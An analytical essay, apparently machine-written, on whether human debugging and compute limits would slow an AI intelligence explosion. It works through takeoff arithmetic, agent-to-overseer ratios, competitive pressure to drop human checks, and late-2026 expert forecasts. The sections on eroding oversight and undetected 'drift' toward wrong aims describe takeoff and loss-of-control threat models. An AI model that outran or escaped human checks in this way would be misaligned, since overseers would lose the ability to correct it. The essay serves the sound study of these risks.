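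The size of the gain from each round of self-improvement matters surprisingly little. If the rounds get shorter fast enough, the same small gain each time is enough to pass every limit in a finite time, but if they don't, no gain per round is large enough.

An example that Ord takes from the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff shows how human checking would slow a takeoff. Suppose AI makes computers faster and runs on those computers. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the next takes one year, the next six months, and speed becomes infinite after four years. If every round also needs two weeks of human checking, speed never becomes infinite. But after ten rounds, or about four years and five months, computers are 1,000 times as fast, and from then on their speed doubles about every two weeks.

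Any fixed human step rules out unlimited growth, but it may not rule out much else. If each round takes two weeks of human work and almost no other time, a year has room for 26 rounds. If capability doubles in each round, it grows that year by a factor of 2^26, or about 67 million. Even with a three-month human step, capability would grow 16-fold in a year. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects capability to become infinite, so the engineer on LessWrong would gain little by proving that it can't.

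A factor of 67 million is also hard to interpret, because how large it seems depends on the scale. Ord points out that chess Elo ratings are the logarithm of a more basic measure of a player's strength. Each doubling of that strength adds about 120 Elo points, so a factor of 67 million, or 26 doublings, adds about 3,100 points, roughly the difference between a beginner and the best chess programs. That is still an enormous gain for one year, but it seems much less close to infinite when measured in Elo points.

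The doublings would probably not continue for a year, partly because research tends to get harder as the easier ideas run out. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has needed ever more research effort. If each two-week round brought a 10% gain instead of a doubling, capability would grow only 12-fold in a year.

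The quickest kinds of improvement are also the most limited. An AI can redesign the program around a model in seconds, but better methods of pretraining, the main stage of a model's training, take months to develop, and a new generation of chip-making machines can take decades. Ord expects the quick improvements to run out soon if nothing else changes. Self-improvement as a whole could also reach the limits of silicon chips, neural networks or the available data.

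Human debugging also matters less when other steps are slow. If training a new model takes 13 weeks and people then spend two weeks checking it, removing that check shortens each round from 15 weeks to 13. That 15% gain in speed would not amount to a takeoff. But if training took a day, removing the same two weeks would make each round 15 times as fast.

Ord finds it plausible that progress would speed up as AI took over more of the work, settle into steady but much faster exponential growth once the rounds could not get any shorter, and then level off. He suggests requiring the leading companies to report their generation times. These reports would be more useful in this dispute if they separated time spent waiting for people from time spent waiting for machines.

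### How many agents people can look after

Human attention also limits how many agents can work at once. Suppose a company has 1,000 people who can debug its agents, each repair takes a person a tenth of a day, and each agent needs one every five days. Together, the people can make 10,000 repairs a day. Each agent needs a fifth of a repair a day, so they can support 50,000 agents. In general, the number is

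people × days between repairs / days per repair

| Days between repairs for each agent (illustrative) | Person-days per repair (illustrative) | Agents that 1,000 people can support |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 | 50,000 |
| 50 | 0.1 | 500,000 |
| 5 | 1 | 5,000 |
| 50 | 1 | 50,000 |

As agents improve, the failures that reach people should become rarer but harder to diagnose, because the agents will learn to fix the easy ones first. Suppose nine in ten failures each take a person 0.05 days and the tenth takes 0.55 days, which gives the same average of 0.1 days. If the agents learn to fix the easy nine, each agent needs help every 50 days instead of every 5, but the same 1,000 people can support only about 91,000 agents, up from 50,000.

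Faster agents don't help either, unless they also make fewer mistakes per task. If agents work ten times as fast and fail just as often per task, each needs help every half day, so 1,000 people can support only 5,000 of them. The agents still do the same total amount of work.

Correlated errors make copies poor at checking one another, but they could also reduce this burden. If 10,000 instances fail because of the same bug, a person may need to find it only once. Somebody still has to recognise that the 10,000 reports come from one fault. If the company investigates each report separately, at a tenth of a day each, the work will take all 1,000 people a full day.

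Fifty thousand agents is a realistic scale. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that within a year or two, the effective workforce of each leading American AI company will grow from a few thousand workers to tens and then hundreds of thousands, nearly all of them AI. With the illustrative figures in the first row of the table, 1,000 people could cope with tens of thousands of agents but not hundreds of thousands.

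### Always needed, needed for a time, or not needed

If people are *always needed* for a fraction *h* of the research cycle, research can speed up by at most a factor of 1/*h*. If that fraction is 10%, research can never run more than ten times as fast, however capable the AI becomes. Progress would approach that limit gradually, and people would have some time to react. This is the engineer's picture, but it leads to a slow takeoff only if the human share stays large. If people are always needed for 0.1% of the work, research could still run almost 1,000 times as fast.

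If people are *needed for a time*, the takeoff could be more sudden than in either of the other cases. Suppose people still do 1% of the cycle while the AI's speed on the rest rises from 100 to 1,000 times the old pace. The whole cycle speeds up only from 50 to 91 times the old pace, so the gains seem to be leveling off. Then AI takes over the last 1%, and the speed jumps from 91 to 1,000 times the old pace. The better the AI is at the rest of the work by then, the bigger the jump. A long period of modest progress would therefore be poor evidence that the danger had passed.

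The jump could be smaller in practice. If AI took over the last 1% of the work in stages, the speedup would rise gradually, reaching 167 times when people did 0.5% of the work and 500 times when they did 0.1%. Once people no longer limited the speed, another slow step, such as waiting for experiments, might limit it instead. The jump would be largest if all the work had to wait for one human approval and a company removed that requirement in a single decision.

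If people are not needed once AI reaches human level, as the respondent on LessWrong argued, there is no later jump of this kind, because the speed-up comes with human-level AI itself. People would have the least warning in this case, because there would be no period when AI did most of the work but still needed help. The takeoff might still not be fast, since Lambert's argument that research loses efficiency as it goes would apply here too, as would any shortage of computing power. With nobody debugging the AI, people might also fail to notice drift.

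Current evidence on breakdowns best fits the middle case, since people at Anthropic have to correct Claude less and less often. This trend does not show when people will no longer be needed to judge the quality of finished research.

### Why developers might drop human checks too soon

A company could remove people from the process before AI can replace them, and it gains more by doing so as AI gets faster. Suppose a human check takes 10% of the research cycle. While people also do all the other work, dropping the check makes the cycle 11% faster. Once AI does the other work 100 times as fast, dropping the check makes the cycle about 12 times as fast. A company might keep the check for years when dropping it would add only 11%, then drop it within a month once the gain is that large, especially if it thinks a rival already has.

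The company doesn't have to announce any such decision. If 1,000 people look after 50,000 agents and the number of agents rises to 500,000, the company can keep every check in place, so that people formally still supervise everything, but give each check a tenth of the time. A repair that used to get 48 minutes of a person's time would then get about five.

Crashes cost companies money, so they have a good reason to keep the checks that catch breakdowns. Checks for drift are easier to drop, because for some time the only visible result may be that the company gets ahead of its competitors.

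The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge argued in 1993, in a passage quoted by Noahpinion, that governments would keep pursuing superhuman AI even if they were terrified of it. He thought the advantages of automation were so great that anyone who banned it would let someone else get there first. The Noahpinion post argues that frightened governments could slow progress but not stop it completely.

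Paul Christiano, who now heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on OpenAI's board, worries about theft as well as competition. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he thinks China could steal a superintelligent model in the middle of an intelligence explosion. The company that built it could then no longer risk slowing down, even if it saw its models going wrong. Christiano wants companies to pause progress on algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026) also quotes him doubting that current risk assessment would detect the problem in time.

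These arguments show that companies would be under pressure to drop human checks, but some might keep them. A company may keep a check that also protects it from lawsuits or a ruined training run, and regulators could require the same check of all competitors. But a forecast that people will stay involved until AI can safely do without them assumes a good deal of restraint.

### Computing power and other limits

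Even if a self-improving AI didn't need people to debug it, it would still have to wait for experiments to run. Researchers disagree about whether a fixed supply of computing power would stop an intelligence explosion. One side thinks many capable AI researchers could make up for scarce computing power by choosing experiments more carefully and testing ideas on small models. The other side thinks ideas eventually have to be tested at full scale, so extra researchers would mostly be waiting for chips.

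Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, examined whether researchers can replace computing power, using the past behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Computing power became much cheaper relative to salaries between 2014 and 2024. If the companies responded by using much more of it per employee, that suggests one can replace the other. Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, which is the percentage by which the ratio of computing power to staff rises when staff become 1% more expensive relative to computing power. If the elasticity is above 1, researchers can largely make up for missing computing power. If it is below 1, adding researchers alone soon stops helping.

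A simple model of the data gave an elasticity of 2.58, which would allow an explosion. But testing an idea for a larger model may require a larger experiment. When Whitfill and Wu counted the number of experiments near the size of the leading models instead of raw computing power, the elasticity was −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that researchers can't replace experiments at all.

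The same 27 data points therefore support opposite conclusions, and the data are weak. Whitfill and Wu lacked better figures, so they assumed that every company in every year spent a third as much on computing power for research as on training its models, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The study leaves the dispute unsettled, but it shows that the answer depends heavily on whether small experiments can stand in for large ones.

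The answer also affects how much human debugging would slow a takeoff. If computing power is the scarcest resource, another experiment can use a stalled experiment's chips while engineers fix the fault, so the delay matters little. A person who finds a fault before an expensive training run may even speed up progress. If clever AI researchers can make up for scarce chips, the human steps are more likely to be the bottleneck.

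Cunningham and colleagues list human labour as a possible bottleneck, along with data and the computing power for training models, running them and doing experiments. They estimate that AI progress would keep speeding up without growth in these inputs only if each one-point rise on Epoch AI's index of AI capability made AI research at least 15% more productive. The actual figure since the arrival of coding agents is about 9%, so the feedback is not yet strong enough, but it has been getting stronger.

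The 9% is a rough estimate based on how much AI companies say their engineers have gained, so the gap between 9% and 15% is not very reassuring. METR's (2026) note on the work calls the calibration "very loose" and says that none of the evidence for particular bottlenecks is overwhelming, and that nobody can rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Forecasts in late 2026

Patel used to be sceptical of an intelligence explosion because he expected shortages of computing power and of data from human experts to hold it back, as he explained in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt*. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that AI as good as the best human AI researchers was at most a couple of years away, and possibly only months. He now expects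 AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030.

Patel's evidence included METR's finding that the pace of progress at Anthropic had doubled, but the speed of AI's progress in mathematics impressed him more. AI went from failing at four-digit addition in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. He argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics AI is best at, because researchers can measure whether a new method works and don't need a deep theory of why it works.

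A reader objected that choosing the right measure is most of the work, just as someone has to choose the right tests to check a repair. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answers that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen, or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. These measures would catch many failures without a person. They would be less useful for detecting drift, because a model with the wrong aims could still master a new game quickly.

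Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, sees about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, gives the same explosion a chance of more than 50% and thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027. They disagree mainly about computing power, not debugging. Erdil doubts that AI could make years of progress in a few months with a fixed supply of chips and data.

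Ramez Naam is also sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), he argued that diminishing returns would make each further gain more expensive, and that there was no sign yet of faster progress. METR's November assessment has weakened his point about the pace of progress, but not the one about diminishing returns. Noahpinion reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also found that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last.

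Other forecasts are mostly closer to Kokotajlo's than to Erdil's, though they concern different events:

- Christiano gives a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows down.
- Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said in May, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, that there was a better than 60% chance of an AI fully training its own successor by the end of 2028.
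- In November, thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, put the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.
- A simple model by Thomas Kwa, listed among METR's notes in February, predicted that AI would do 99% of AI research and development in about 2032.

The small difference between Kwa's 99% and Clark's "fully" has a large effect on the speed of research. If AI works 1,000 times as fast as people, research runs 91 times as fast when the last 1% still has to wait for people, and 1,000 times as fast when none of it does.
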